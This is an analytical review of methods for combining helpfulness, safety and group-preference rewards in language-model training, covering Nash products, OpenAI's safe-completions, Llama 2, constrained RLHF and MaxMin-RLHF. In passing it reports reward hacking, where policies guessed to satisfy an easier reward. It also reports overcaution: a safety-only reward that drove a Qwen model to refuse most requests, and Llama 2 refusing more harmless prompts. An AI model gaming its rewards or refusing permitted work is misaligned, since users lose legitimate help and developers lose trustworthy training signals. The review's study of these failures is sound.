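When γ = 1, the Inada transformation turns a score r above the threshold τ into log(r − (τ − 1)). If a developer transforms every reward this way and all scores are above their thresholds, the total is the logarithm of a Nash product whose disagreement point is one unit below each threshold. Changing γ gives other welfare functions in a family that *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) also uses. The family gives the sum at γ = 0, the Nash product at γ = 1 and the minimum as γ grows without limit.

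Below the threshold, the Inada transformation differs from Nash bargaining. The logarithm of a gain falls to minus infinity as the gain approaches zero and is undefined at or below zero, whereas the Inada transformation keeps falling at a constant slope. A policy therefore gets a usable reward even if it starts below the disagreement point. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) solves the same problem by replacing each gain with a smooth function that is always positive and nearly equals the gain when the gain is large.

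However, the setting that Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose leaves helpfulness untransformed, so it is not a Nash product. Above the harmlessness threshold, its total is the logarithm of the product e^helpfulness × (harmlessness + 1). Each extra point of helpfulness multiplies this product by about 2.7, no matter how helpful the response already is.

For the log-sigmoid, each party's utility is the probability that a response beats the reference response on that party's reward, and the disagreement point is a probability of zero. The reference response has a similar role, since each reward model measures responses relative to it, and a stock refusal is a natural candidate for what an assistant would say if helpfulness and harmlessness could not agree. But if the reference were the disagreement point in Nash's sense, a response that fell below it on either reward would be unacceptable, whereas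 the log-sigmoid only makes that response less likely.

Neither transformation keeps the Nash product's independence from each reward's unit, which *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists among the product's advantages. The Inada formula places its disagreement point one unit below the threshold, so doubling all the scores and the threshold changes the result unless that distance also doubles. In the log-sigmoid, a larger unit makes the test stricter, because the same difference in quality then represents more agreement among raters.

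### Thresholds, judges and missing comparisons

The developer still has to choose how much each reward counts. Wang and colleagues avoid weights, but they acknowledge that the references have a similar effect, since lowering one reward's reference makes that reward level off sooner and shifts training towards the other. When they used reinforcement learning on both rewards, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile because the best weighted sum had also favoured helpfulness. They say their choices are probably not optimal. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use one threshold for all prompts, although the zero of a Bradley-Terry reward can differ between prompts. When Wang and colleagues fixed their reference at zero for every prompt, the log-sigmoid did worse than the raw reward.

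Both evaluations rely on models as judges. Fu and colleagues ran a small check of this practice, in which two of them compared 200 pairs of responses from one of their own experiments. They agreed with each other on 78% of the pairs and with OpenAI's GPT-5 nano on about 75%. This suggests that a model judge can agree with a person almost as often as another person does, but the check used a different judge and a different method, so it doesn't validate the Gemma or T5 judges.

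Wang and colleagues compare their method with a weighted sum of the rewards, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare theirs with an unweighted sum. Neither paper's main comparison includes a minimum or a direct product of the scores. The results therefore support transforming the rewards before adding them over adding them unchanged, but they don't show that this works better than other rules that also give low scores more influence.

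*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing comparison, but its rewards are either 0 or 1. A concave transformation can only shift and rescale a reward with two possible values. If both rewards have the same reference, the log-sigmoid sum is therefore a rescaled plain sum, and the paper's training method removes any difference of scale. The minimum and the product are also the same rule here, since each equals 1 only when both rewards are 1.

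In one test, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters received one reward for solving a maths problem and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. When trained on correctness alone, it solved 48.1% of test problems within four attempts. The solve rate fell to 13.8% under the plain sum, with answers averaging only nine tokens, and to 14.2% under the minimum. Bare guesses are short and occasionally right, so both rules rewarded guessing. In another test, the second reward was for a negative final answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The solve rate was 2.6% under the plain sum and 38.7% under the minimum, but with a larger model it ended at about 5% or less under both rules. When rewards are yes-or-no checks, concavity does not prevent the policy from pursuing the easier one.

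The logical AND can also favor the wrong response when a goal is ambiguous. Suppose a request has two equally likely readings. One response has a 99% chance of being good under the first and a 30% chance under the second, while a compromise has a 60% chance under each. The transformed sum picks the compromise, which has a 36% chance of being good under both readings, compared with 30% for the first response. But if only one reading is correct, the first response will satisfy the user about 65% of the time and the compromise only 60%. The appropriate total is then the average of the probabilities, which a developer can get by adding Fu and colleagues' untransformed probabilities, weighted by how likely each reading is. Taking logarithms first makes sense if the user wants both things, or if failing under either reading would be bad enough to justify giving up some chance of success.

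## Products, thresholds and constraints for combining helpfulness with safety

Adding log-sigmoid rewards ranks responses in the same order as multiplying probabilities. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, which multiplies scores directly. When a prompt raises a safety issue, the reward for a response is its helpfulness score times its safety score, each between 0 and 1.

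### Scoring the answer instead of the request

OpenAI trained its earlier models to answer safe requests in full and refuse unsafe ones. This works badly for dual-use requests, which can have harmless or harmful purposes. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which o3, trained this way, received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It gave exact figures in reply to the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

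The goal behind a dual-use request is ambiguous, since the user might be preparing a firework display or building a bomb. Safe-completion training doesn't require the model to decide which. GPT-5 withheld the figures, referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. This response gives an attacker very little, though it also leaves an honest technician without a full answer.

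The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully complies with OpenAI's written policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline or minor one. For illicit behaviour, the policy's test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. A broad overview of how thieves steal cars is acceptable, but targeted, actionable help isn't. If the user openly says they want to cause harm, the model should refuse under the policy even if the information is general.

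The helpfulness score is high if an answer does well on either of two kinds of help. Direct help means doing what the user asked. Indirect help means supporting the user's wellbeing and underlying goals, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. The reward is then

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety.

### What multiplication changes

Suppose a detailed answer scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while a guarded answer scores 0.6 for both.

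| Rule | Detailed answer | Guarded answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.3 | 1.2 | Detailed |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.36 | Guarded |
| Sum, with 0.5 added to each safety score | 1.8 | 1.7 | Detailed |
| Product, with 0.5 added to each safety score | 0.80 | 0.66 | Detailed |

As with the Nash product, doubling every safety score would leave the winner unchanged, but moving the zero point can change it. OpenAI's zero at least has a definite meaning, because the policy describes what a severe violation is, but the grader still has to apply it consistently. A lenient grader that used only the upper half of the range might give the detailed answer 0.65 for safety and the guarded answer 0.8. Multiplied by helpfulness, these scores would become 0.65 and 0.48, so training would favour the detailed answer.

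Multiplication also changes how much extra helpfulness adds to the reward. Raising an answer's helpfulness by 0.1 adds 0.1 if its safety score is 1, 0.03 if it is 0.3, and nothing if it is 0. Under a sum it always adds 0.1, even if the answer is a set of instructions for making a weapon. A sum therefore ranks the more thorough of two equally unsafe answers higher, although thoroughness probably makes such an answer more dangerous.

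A helpfulness score of 0 also makes the reward 0, so the method needs to give credit for indirect helpfulness. Without that credit, a perfectly safe but bare refusal would earn 0, the same as a dangerous answer, and a complete answer with a safety score of 0.1 would beat it by earning 0.1. Since helpfulness can't exceed 1, no answer can earn more than its safety score, so a fully safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.5 beats every answer whose safety score is below 0.5.

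OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account for general readers, describes the two parts as a "safety constraint" and "helpfulness maximization". The formula is looser than a constraint because it multiplies the two scores, which allows a trade-off unless one of them is zero. An answer that scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety earns 0.8, while a fully compliant answer with a helpfulness score of 0.7 earns only 0.7. A 20% lower safety score gives a higher reward if helpfulness is more than 25% higher.

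Giving severe violations a reward of zero doesn't rule them out either, because training maximises the average reward. Suppose one way of answering has a helpfulness score of 0.9 and is fully safe 99% of the time, but produces a severe violation the other 1%. Its average reward is 0.891. A more careful way of answering, which is always safe but has a helpfulness score of 0.85, has an average reward of only 0.85. Each violation lowers the reward by 0.9, however much damage it would do.

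OpenAI's formula looks like a Nash product with the disagreement point at zero for both scores, but it is hard to interpret as bargaining because zero is the worst possible safety score, not the score that would result from failing to agree. If one party represented helpfulness and another represented safety, failing to agree would naturally lead to a refusal. A refusal already has the highest possible safety score, so the safety party could gain nothing from any answer, and Nash's method would have no mutually beneficial agreement to select.

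### Evidence from OpenAI's comparisons

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had a set-up like that of o4-mini, an earlier reasoning model, and differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, data and general ability. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, two thirds of which were about illicit behaviour. A reasoning model labelled the prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious, marked each answer safe or unsafe, and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

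In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a full point on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts is an almost automatic result of the scoring, which gives a bare refusal 1, a refusal with safety education 2 and concrete alternatives 3. A model trained to offer alternatives will therefore score higher than one trained to refuse outright. The averages also exclude unsafe answers, so they cover a somewhat different set of answers for each model.

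The human evaluation is better evidence because the reviewers used their own judgement, without seeing OpenAI's policy. Three to five people compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Model | Rated safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
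| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The rest of the helpfulness comparisons were ties. Reviewers also tended to prefer the safe-completion models when weighing helpfulness and safety together. In the controlled pair, the share of answers they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. The share for GPT-5 Thinking was half that for o3.

On 620 prompts related to biological weapons risks, the controlled models were about equally safe, and safe-completion training raised helpfulness by roughly half a point. The grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, against 42.7% of o3's. A graded safety score could produce this difference in harm, since it rewards the policy for making a violation milder, even if the answer is still unsafe.

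None of these experiments isolates the effect of multiplication, because none replaced the product with a sum, a minimum or a threshold while keeping the rest of the training the same. Even the controlled comparison changed the whole safety-training procedure. The safe-completion model first learned from examples of direct answers, partial answers and refusals with alternatives, and reinforcement learning then rewarded indirect help. A weighted sum that rewarded indirect help might have produced much of the same improvement.

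OpenAI stated in the system card for GPT-5, a report published with the model, that all GPT-5 models use safe-completions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead uses the term for a metric, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions are not disallowed under the safety policies. Its sections on training and safe completions give no reward formula, so they don't show whether OpenAI still multiplies the scores. OpenAI also trained Astra to become more conservative with users flagged as potentially high-risk, which brings back some judgement about who is asking.

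### Llama 2's switch between two reward models

Two years earlier, Meta had used a rule that never combined the two scores for any one response. *Llama 2* (2023) describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which Meta trained because a single model would have to learn both which answer is better and which prompts are adversarial. For each response, the rule picks one of their scores:

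R = safety score, if the prompt has a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15

R = helpfulness score, otherwise

The tags mark prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. Meta then applied the logit function, log(R / (1 − R)), to turn the score between 0 and 1 back into an unbounded one. It then whitened the results, a form of normalisation that stabilised training and kept the reward in proportion to the KL penalty.

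Of the two answers above, the detailed one wins by 1.0 to 0.6 if the prompt is untagged, since both pass the threshold, but the guarded one wins by 0.6 to 0.3 if the prompt is tagged. On untagged prompts, a higher safety score above the threshold does not increase the reward, but a small drop across the threshold can change it sharply. For an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9, a drop in the safety score from 0.15 to 0.14 lowers the reward from 0.9 to 0.14, or from about 2.2 to −1.8 after the logit.

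The switch also compares scores from different reward models as if they meant the same thing. Suppose an untagged prompt is dangerous. A safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.05 receives a reward of 0.05, while an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 receives 0.14. The rule would rank the unsafe answer higher, even though only the refusal passes the safety test.

Meta reports that on its safety test set, 89% of the responses the threshold flagged were unsafe (its precision), but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe responses (its recall). On an untagged prompt, the unsafe responses it missed would be scored for helpfulness alone, so the method relies heavily on tagging the right prompts.

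Helpfulness does not affect the reward on tagged prompts, which could encourage the policy to refuse. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives an example of this problem in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with only a safety classifier's verdicts as the reward. The model became almost perfectly safe by refusing an extremely large share of requests. A hybrid reward that also penalised excessive refusal and included a score for response quality raised the safety rate from about 60% to over 97% and marginally improved quality on a general benchmark.

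Meta's tests showed a milder form of the same problem. Its researchers kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and trained six versions of the model with different amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples. As the safety data increased, the mean safety score rose substantially and the mean helpfulness score stayed constant, but the model also refused more harmless requests, especially borderline ones that sounded unsafe. The helpfulness score didn't reveal this, probably because it came from a separate set of helpfulness prompts. Both scores also came from Meta's own reward models. The experiment varied the amount of safety data, not the combining rule, so it provides little evidence on whether switching is better than adding or multiplying.

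### Targets with self-adjusting weights

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) reason that if a reward stops tracking quality above a certain level, the policy should raise the reward only to that level, which they call the proxy point.

The researchers studied a small case in which GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely its wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The researchers used an average of other automatic measures of language quality and diversity as a stand-in for the true reward. When they maximised either reward alone, this evaluation score rose and then fell. The reward value at which the score peaked is called the proxy point. Because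 the two rewards are correlated, fitting a surface to the results for both gave different proxy points from those found for each reward separately.

The version that performed best at the end of training keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting policy while holding every reward at its target:

minimise KL(new policy, starting policy), subject to average rewardᵢ = θᵢ for every i

Here θᵢ is the proxy point for reward i. To solve this, the training algorithm gives each reward an adjustable weight μᵢ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and looks for a policy that maximises

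−KL + Σ μᵢ × (average rewardᵢ − θᵢ)

while the weights move to minimise the same expression. In practice, each weight rises in proportion to how far its reward is below the target and falls in proportion to how far it is above. The weight can become negative, in which case the policy gains by lowering that reward. The researchers limit each weight to between −1 and 1.

They also tested a version that requires each reward to be at least θᵢ, and one that maximises a weighted sum of the rewards but caps each at θᵢ. Over five runs each, the equality and minimum versions achieved higher evaluation scores than ordinary PPO with fixed weights. The capped sum did worse than both, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The comparison with PPO was fair in its tuning, since they used 10 trial runs to choose the fixed weights and the same number to find the proxy points. The equality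 version also remained more stable than PPO when training lasted three times as long.

The targets have to be fairly accurate. Targets 10% too low led to faster early progress but a lower final score, and targets 10% too high led to overoptimization. Finding them requires access to the true reward or a good substitute, which developers usually lack. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the work of finding targets with a search that adjusts them during a single run, but they caution that the range of workable targets was small in their experiment and that they had only two rewards.

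The standard theoretical guarantee for this kind of training applies to the average of the policies produced during training, not to the final one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that averaging the parameters of a large model isn't possible in practice, and replaces the adjustable weight with a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost exceeds the limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) instead develops an algorithm with a guarantee for the final policy. The details of the weight updates also matter. When Dai and colleagues reused the equality method with one learned reward model, the function that kept the weights between −1 and 1 slowed their adjustment, so the team clipped the weights to that range instead.

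Targets are unusually well suited to rewards with different scales. If a designer doubles a reward or adds 10 to it, and changes its target in the same way, exactly the same policies meet the target. The designer doesn't have to decide how much of one reward is worth a unit of another, but does have to know how much of each is enough. At least one policy must also be able to meet all the targets together.

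### What a veto gains and loses

Under a veto, an answer that fails one test can't make up for it by doing well on others. The main advantage is that nobody has to decide how much helpfulness would justify a serious safety violation. A veto also makes a reward harder to exploit, because a very high helpfulness score can't offset a failure.

A sum can have much the same effect if the safety weight is large enough. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes training a model to ask clarifying questions when a request may be risky. The reward adds a safety score of 0 or 1, a helpfulness score and a bonus for asking fewer questions, and subtracts a penalty for refusing harmless requests. If the model asks at least one question and the safety weight is larger than the other three weights combined, no unsafe answer can score higher than a safe one. The designers first tried rewards from earlier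 work on interactive models, but the bonus for brevity discouraged the model from asking questions when it needed to. Even with a dominant safety weight, the sum gives more helpful unsafe answers a higher reward than less helpful ones.

Some developers combine vetoes and sums. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives this rule for a model that uses a retrieval tool:

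R = P_h × P_f × (R_s + R_c − P_r)

P_h is 0 if the model hallucinates a tool call, and P_f penalises formatting errors. R_s gives up to 1.5 points for safety on harmful prompts and 0.5 on prompts that are only sensitive. R_c gives 1 point for answering a sensitive prompt instead of refusing, and P_r subtracts 0.4 for each retrieval fault.

The veto here applies only to malfunctions, so safety and compliance can still be traded against each other. On a sensitive prompt, an unsafe answer can earn 1 point for compliance, while a safe refusal earns only 0.5. The veto can also raise a reward, because multiplying by zero is a penalty only if the rest of the reward is positive. An unsafe answer to a harmful prompt with one retrieval fault earns −0.4, but if the model also hallucinates a tool call, its reward rises to 0. OpenAI's method, which multiplies two scores, avoids this problem because neither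 score can be negative.

A veto's main disadvantage is that it gives a grader's mistakes more weight. At Llama 2's threshold, 11% of the responses caught weren't unsafe, yet on an untagged prompt they would lose all credit for helpfulness. With OpenAI's product of the two scores, by contrast, an error of 0.05 in the safety score changes the reward by at most 0.05. A veto can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from, because if every sampled answer to a difficult prompt scores zero, the reward doesn't show which was closest to acceptable.

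A limit on average harm avoids that problem but protects individual users less well. Safe RLHF (2023) maximises average helpfulness minus a KL penalty while keeping the average cost, a learned measure of harmfulness, within a limit. If 99 answers have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 100, the average is 1, so a limit of 1 would allow all 100 answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods that tighten this condition, either by requiring high confidence that the policy is safe or by constraining the whole distribution of costs.

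Vetoes are much harder to justify for rival readings of an ambiguous goal than for safety, because a developer usually wants every answer to be safe, whereas only one reading may be correct. If each of 10 readings independently vetoed 20% of the available actions, about 11% of the actions would survive. With 50 readings, only about one in 70,000 would. A reading with a 1% chance of being right would block as much as one with a 90% chance, much as an improbable reward function can determine the route of Alice's robot once that function is in the sample. A veto therefore makes more sense for a harm that would be unacceptable even at a 1% risk than for every outcome that scores badly under some reading.

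## Average, minimum and Nash welfare across principles and groups of people

Williams trained policies with seven rules and found almost no difference between them, although the choice of rule decided whether response A, B or C won in the earlier example.

### Seven rules for a dozen principles

Williams started with pairs of responses to prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo judged each pair on one principle at a time, for example by choosing the more factual response "regardless of how good the answer is from other perspectives". Williams reports 12 principles but lists 13: helpfulness, ethicality, factuality, toxicity, sycophancy, empathy, relevance, context, bias, understandability, repetitiveness, detail and conciseness. Williams trained a separate reward model for each principle, then used PPO to train the policy on the combined score.

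The rules were a weighted sum, the minimum, the soft minimum, the median, the mean minus the variance, a low quantile based on the worst third of the scores, and the root of the Nash product. The weights for the sum came from a logistic regression on human preferences, while the other rules treated all principles alike.

The baseline policy was trained with a single reward model. GPT-3.5 Turbo also supplied the judgements for this model, but it applied broad principles from a list Anthropic had written for this kind of training.

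On held-out pairs, every combination tested matched human choices more often than the single reward model did, and all of them did about equally well. Williams left the variance penalty out of this test, reasoning that it affects only the size of training steps, although it can also change which response ranks first. When GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained policies, it strongly preferred those trained under each of the seven rules to the baseline. Williams describes the differences between rules as "indistinguishable from noise".

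That comparison of rules used only GPT-2-medium, the smallest of five policies in the study. Crowdworkers also talked with two versions of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and chose between their replies about 4,200 times. They preferred the version trained on separate principles by a large margin, but that version combined the principles' rewards with the weighted sum. The human evidence therefore supports splitting the reward into principles, but it doesn't show how best to recombine them. According to GPT-4 Turbo, the benefit of splitting shrank as policies got larger.

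The result for the Nash product is hard to interpret, because the product needs positive gains and Williams doesn't say how the experiment handled negative scores. With 12 principles, an odd number of negative scores makes the product negative, and a negative number has no real twelfth root. With 13 principles the root exists, but changing the sign of one score still reverses the sign of the product. If the program added a constant to make every score positive, the size of that constant determined how much the rule differed from the mean.

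### Statements that a group can agree on

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, had already found something similar with people in place of principles. They asked small groups in the UK for written opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, then wrote 16 statements that the group might accept. A reward model predicted each person's agreement with each statement from that person's written opinion, and a welfare function combined the predictions:

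W = ((1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is the predicted agreement of person i, and α measures aversion to inequality. Raising α moves the rule from the mean through the Nash product towards the minimum, as in the family of welfare functions described earlier.

In one experiment, researchers selected statements using the mean, the Nash product and the minimum. Participants rated their agreement with each statement, and the researchers computed all three kinds of welfare from the ratings. No rule did best on its own measure, although each was expected to. The only difference distinguishable from chance was that statements selected by the mean had higher minimum agreement than those selected by the minimum.

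Whose opinions went into the statement mattered more. When the researchers silently left some members' opinions out of the model's input, those members were more likely to dissent from the statement.

Bakker and colleagues suggest that the three rules led to similar outcomes because the mean already raised the agreement of the least satisfied members. The zero-point problem may also have contributed. Their reward model learned from pairs of statements rated by the same person, so it could score one member far below everyone else on every statement, in which case the minimum rule would pick that member's favourite. Using a single network may keep the levels roughly comparable across people, but the training loss doesn't enforce this.

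### Possible explanations for the lack of difference

The principles in Williams's experiment overlap, and some were fairly strongly correlated. A response that beats another on every principle also wins under the mean, the median, the minimum and, if all scores are positive, the Nash product. Suppose the differences between two responses are normally distributed on each of 12 principles. If the differences are independent, one response wins on all 12 in about one pair in 2,000. If every two differences have a correlation of 0.5, this happens in 15% of pairs, and the rules can still disagree on the rest.

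Two rules may disagree and still get similar scores on a test. If they pick different winners in 10% of pairs, and one of them matches the human choice in 60% of those, their overall accuracies differ by only 2 percentage points.

The tests also measured overall preference, which the minimum rule is not meant to improve. For example, the sycophancy reward model was the only one to receive a negative weight in the logistic regression, because the responses people preferred were more sycophantic than the ones they rejected. The weighted sum therefore rewarded flattery slightly, while the rules that treated all principles alike penalized it. A test that scores rules by agreement with the same kind of human choices can't show that avoiding flattery is an improvement. Williams similarly argues that a zero or positive sycophancy weight lowers measured accuracy a little but may produce what people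 actually want.

The small policy, GPT-2-medium, and the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, probably added noise. The judge had to pick a winner even when two responses were equally poor. Its verdicts on Llama 2 roughly matched the crowdworkers' combined rate of wins and ties, which is some evidence that it is a reasonable judge, but the policies in that comparison differed a lot.

These objections apply less to the experiment by Bakker and colleagues, which used a large model and human raters and measured the welfare that each rule was supposed to maximise. But its optimisation was weaker. Picking the best of 16 statements corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 1.8, and several rules may often pick the same statement. There may also have been little conflict to resolve, because all group members leaned the same way on about half of the questions in the main evaluation, which were similar to those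 used in training.

### Training for the worst-off group

In their first test in *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to write film reviews, using preference data designed to contain a conflict. A majority group, which supplied 80% of the data, wanted positive reviews, and a minority group wanted short ones. A policy trained with a single reward model wrote positive but long reviews, while one trained for the worst-off group wrote positive and short ones. This was an easy case because a review can be both positive and short, and neither group cared much about what the other wanted.

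The method works without group labels for the raters. It starts with two reward models and assigns each rater to whichever model better predicts that rater's choices. It then retrains each model on its assigned raters and repeats both steps. During reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy using only that group's reward.

A larger test used Tulu 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with opposing preferences. GPT-4 simulated the raters. In one pair, one group wanted answers a primary school pupil could understand, while the other wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. In four iterations, the clustering method assigned every rater to the right group.

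The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's taste, preferred the trained policy to the original Tulu 2. In each cell, the first figure is for the first group named. The last column is for a reward model trained on data with ten times as many raters from the first group as from the second.

| Groups | Minimum rule | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
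| Simple, expert | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| Concise, informative | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| Friendly, unfriendly | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The minimum rule raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points compared with the 10-to-1 reward model, and the majority seems to have lost almost nothing. Chakraborty and colleagues also tried ratios of 2 to 1 and 6 to 1. A single reward model never beat the minimum rule by much more than one point for the majority at any ratio.

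However, the comparison with equal groups is fairer, because the reward models for the minimum rule appear to have learned from equal numbers of raters. In that comparison, the second group gained 8, 2 and 3 points. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The experiment also lacks a policy trained on the average of the two learned rewards, so its results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the minimum rule and how much from modelling the groups separately.

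One policy could please both people who want friendly answers and people who want unfriendly ones, perhaps because the groups agreed more than their descriptions suggest. With equal numbers of raters, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's on the simple-or-expert task. If the groups had judged the same pairs in opposite ways, those figures would have summed to 100%. Another possibility is that the policy favoured different groups on different prompts. The method allows this because it compares average rewards over many prompts, whereas taking the minimum for each response would push every answer towards a compromise.

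The method also compares the groups' average rewards directly, so an arbitrary shift in the zero point of one group's model could direct all the training to the other group. The method doesn't weight groups by size, so a group with 1% of the raters counts as much as one with 99%.

### How one reward model combines conflicting preferences

A developer who trains one reward model on everyone's comparisons is already using an aggregation rule. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the model's predicted probabilities move towards the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by how much data each group supplied. Suppose 80% of the data comes from raters who prefer one response 90% of the time, and 20% from raters who prefer it 10% of the time. The pooled probability is 74%, so the model still gives the majority's choice the higher reward. The difference in reward is about 1.05, less than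 half the 2.2 that the majority's data alone would have produced.

Chakraborty and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much a group loses under a single reward model, compared with a policy trained for that group alone, and call this an impossibility result. Their proof drops a square in its last step, so the stated size of the bound is doubtful. The broader claim, that a small group with unusual preferences tends to lose from pooling, is plausible. But no single policy, including one trained with the minimum rule, can be best for two groups that want opposite things.

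*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys results showing that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score here is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. The hidden rule is therefore the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method.

The proof is short. At the best fit, changing the reward of a response y cannot improve the predictions, which requires

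Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

where z is a randomly drawn alternative. The right-hand side rises with r(y), so a higher Borda score always goes with a higher reward. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give every response its own score. Real reward models have neither, so they follow the Borda ranking only approximately.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons. Y beats X in 40% and Z in 100%, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore ranks Y first, although most raters prefer X. Halpern and colleagues point out that Borda tends to favour broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, and that critics think this gives bland answers an advantage.

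A small change in data processing can reverse the result. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair and discard the size of the majority before training. The reward model then ranks responses by how many of these votes they win (the Copeland rule). X wins both of its votes, so it moves into first place.

The choice of responses to compare can also change the winner. If the developer adds three near-copies of X to the example, raters compare Y mostly with versions of X, which 60% of them prefer to Y. X's average falls to 54% and Y's to 52%, so X wins. This matters in practice because language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Variance normalisation had a similar weakness: adding a response that no one would choose could change the winner.

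Pooling judgements can hide differences in how people interpret the question, as well as differences in taste. Williams describes distributional preference learning, a method that estimates a range of possible rewards for each response instead of a single number. On one preference dataset it detected, without labels, that some judgements of which response was "better" reflected helpfulness and others harmlessness. The choice of rule mattered here, because optimising a low quantile of the range made the model less vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get around safety training.

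### When a compromise is available

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* keeps each party's comparisons separate and then applies a rule the developer has chosen. In its opening example, half of the population gives three options rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. A reward model trained on the pooled comparisons gives all three options the same reward. With separate rewards, the Nash product and the minimum both select the middle option.

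The utilitarian rule, which takes the mean, still ranks the options equally, because each has an average reward of 0.5. If the middle option were worth 0.6 to each party, all three rules would choose it. If it were worth 0.4, the utilitarian rule would choose either extreme, while the Nash product and the minimum would still choose the middle. So the choice of rule matters when a compromise is worth less than the average of the extremes but still gives each party something.

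Randomising can remove even this difference. A coin toss between the extremes gives each party an expected reward of 0.5, so the Nash product and the minimum rank it above a compromise worth 0.4 if the developer applies them to expected rewards. A language model that samples its responses can behave like a coin toss. The guarantees for these three rules in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* compare only policies that always give the same response to a prompt, so they don't cover policies that randomise.

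### Proofs and tests for the welfare family

The formula that Bakker and colleagues used requires positive utilities. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* meets this requirement by adding a constant to every reward. The paper's theoretical guarantees hold only for a fixed constant, because changing the constant can change which policy is best.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, allow negative rewards. They combine people's reward models with a family of rules that satisfies six axioms from social choice theory. One formula that accepts negative scores and covers the whole range from the minimum to the maximum is

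(1/a) × log((1/n) Σ e^(a × rᵢ))

It approaches the minimum as *a* goes to −∞, the mean as *a* goes to 0, and the maximum as *a* goes to ∞. With the earlier scores of 9, 8 and 1 for A, 5, 5 and 5 for B, and 7, 6 and 3 for C, A wins at *a* = −0.1, C at *a* = −0.2 and B at *a* = −0.5.

Adding the same constant to everyone's scores doesn't change this formula's ranking, but adding a constant to one person's scores has the same effect as changing that person's weight. At *a* = −0.5, adding 2 points multiplies the weight by about 0.37. Someone whose reward model happens to give high scores therefore has less influence when *a* is negative.

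People may also have a reason to misreport their preferences. Park and colleagues give the example of users who submit extreme ratings to pull an overall score towards their own view. They design a system of charges that makes honest reporting the best strategy for raters. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* assumes honest reports and cites later work showing that its procedure may be open to manipulation. This problem doesn't arise when the parties to a bargain are principles, such as factuality, or rival readings of a goal.

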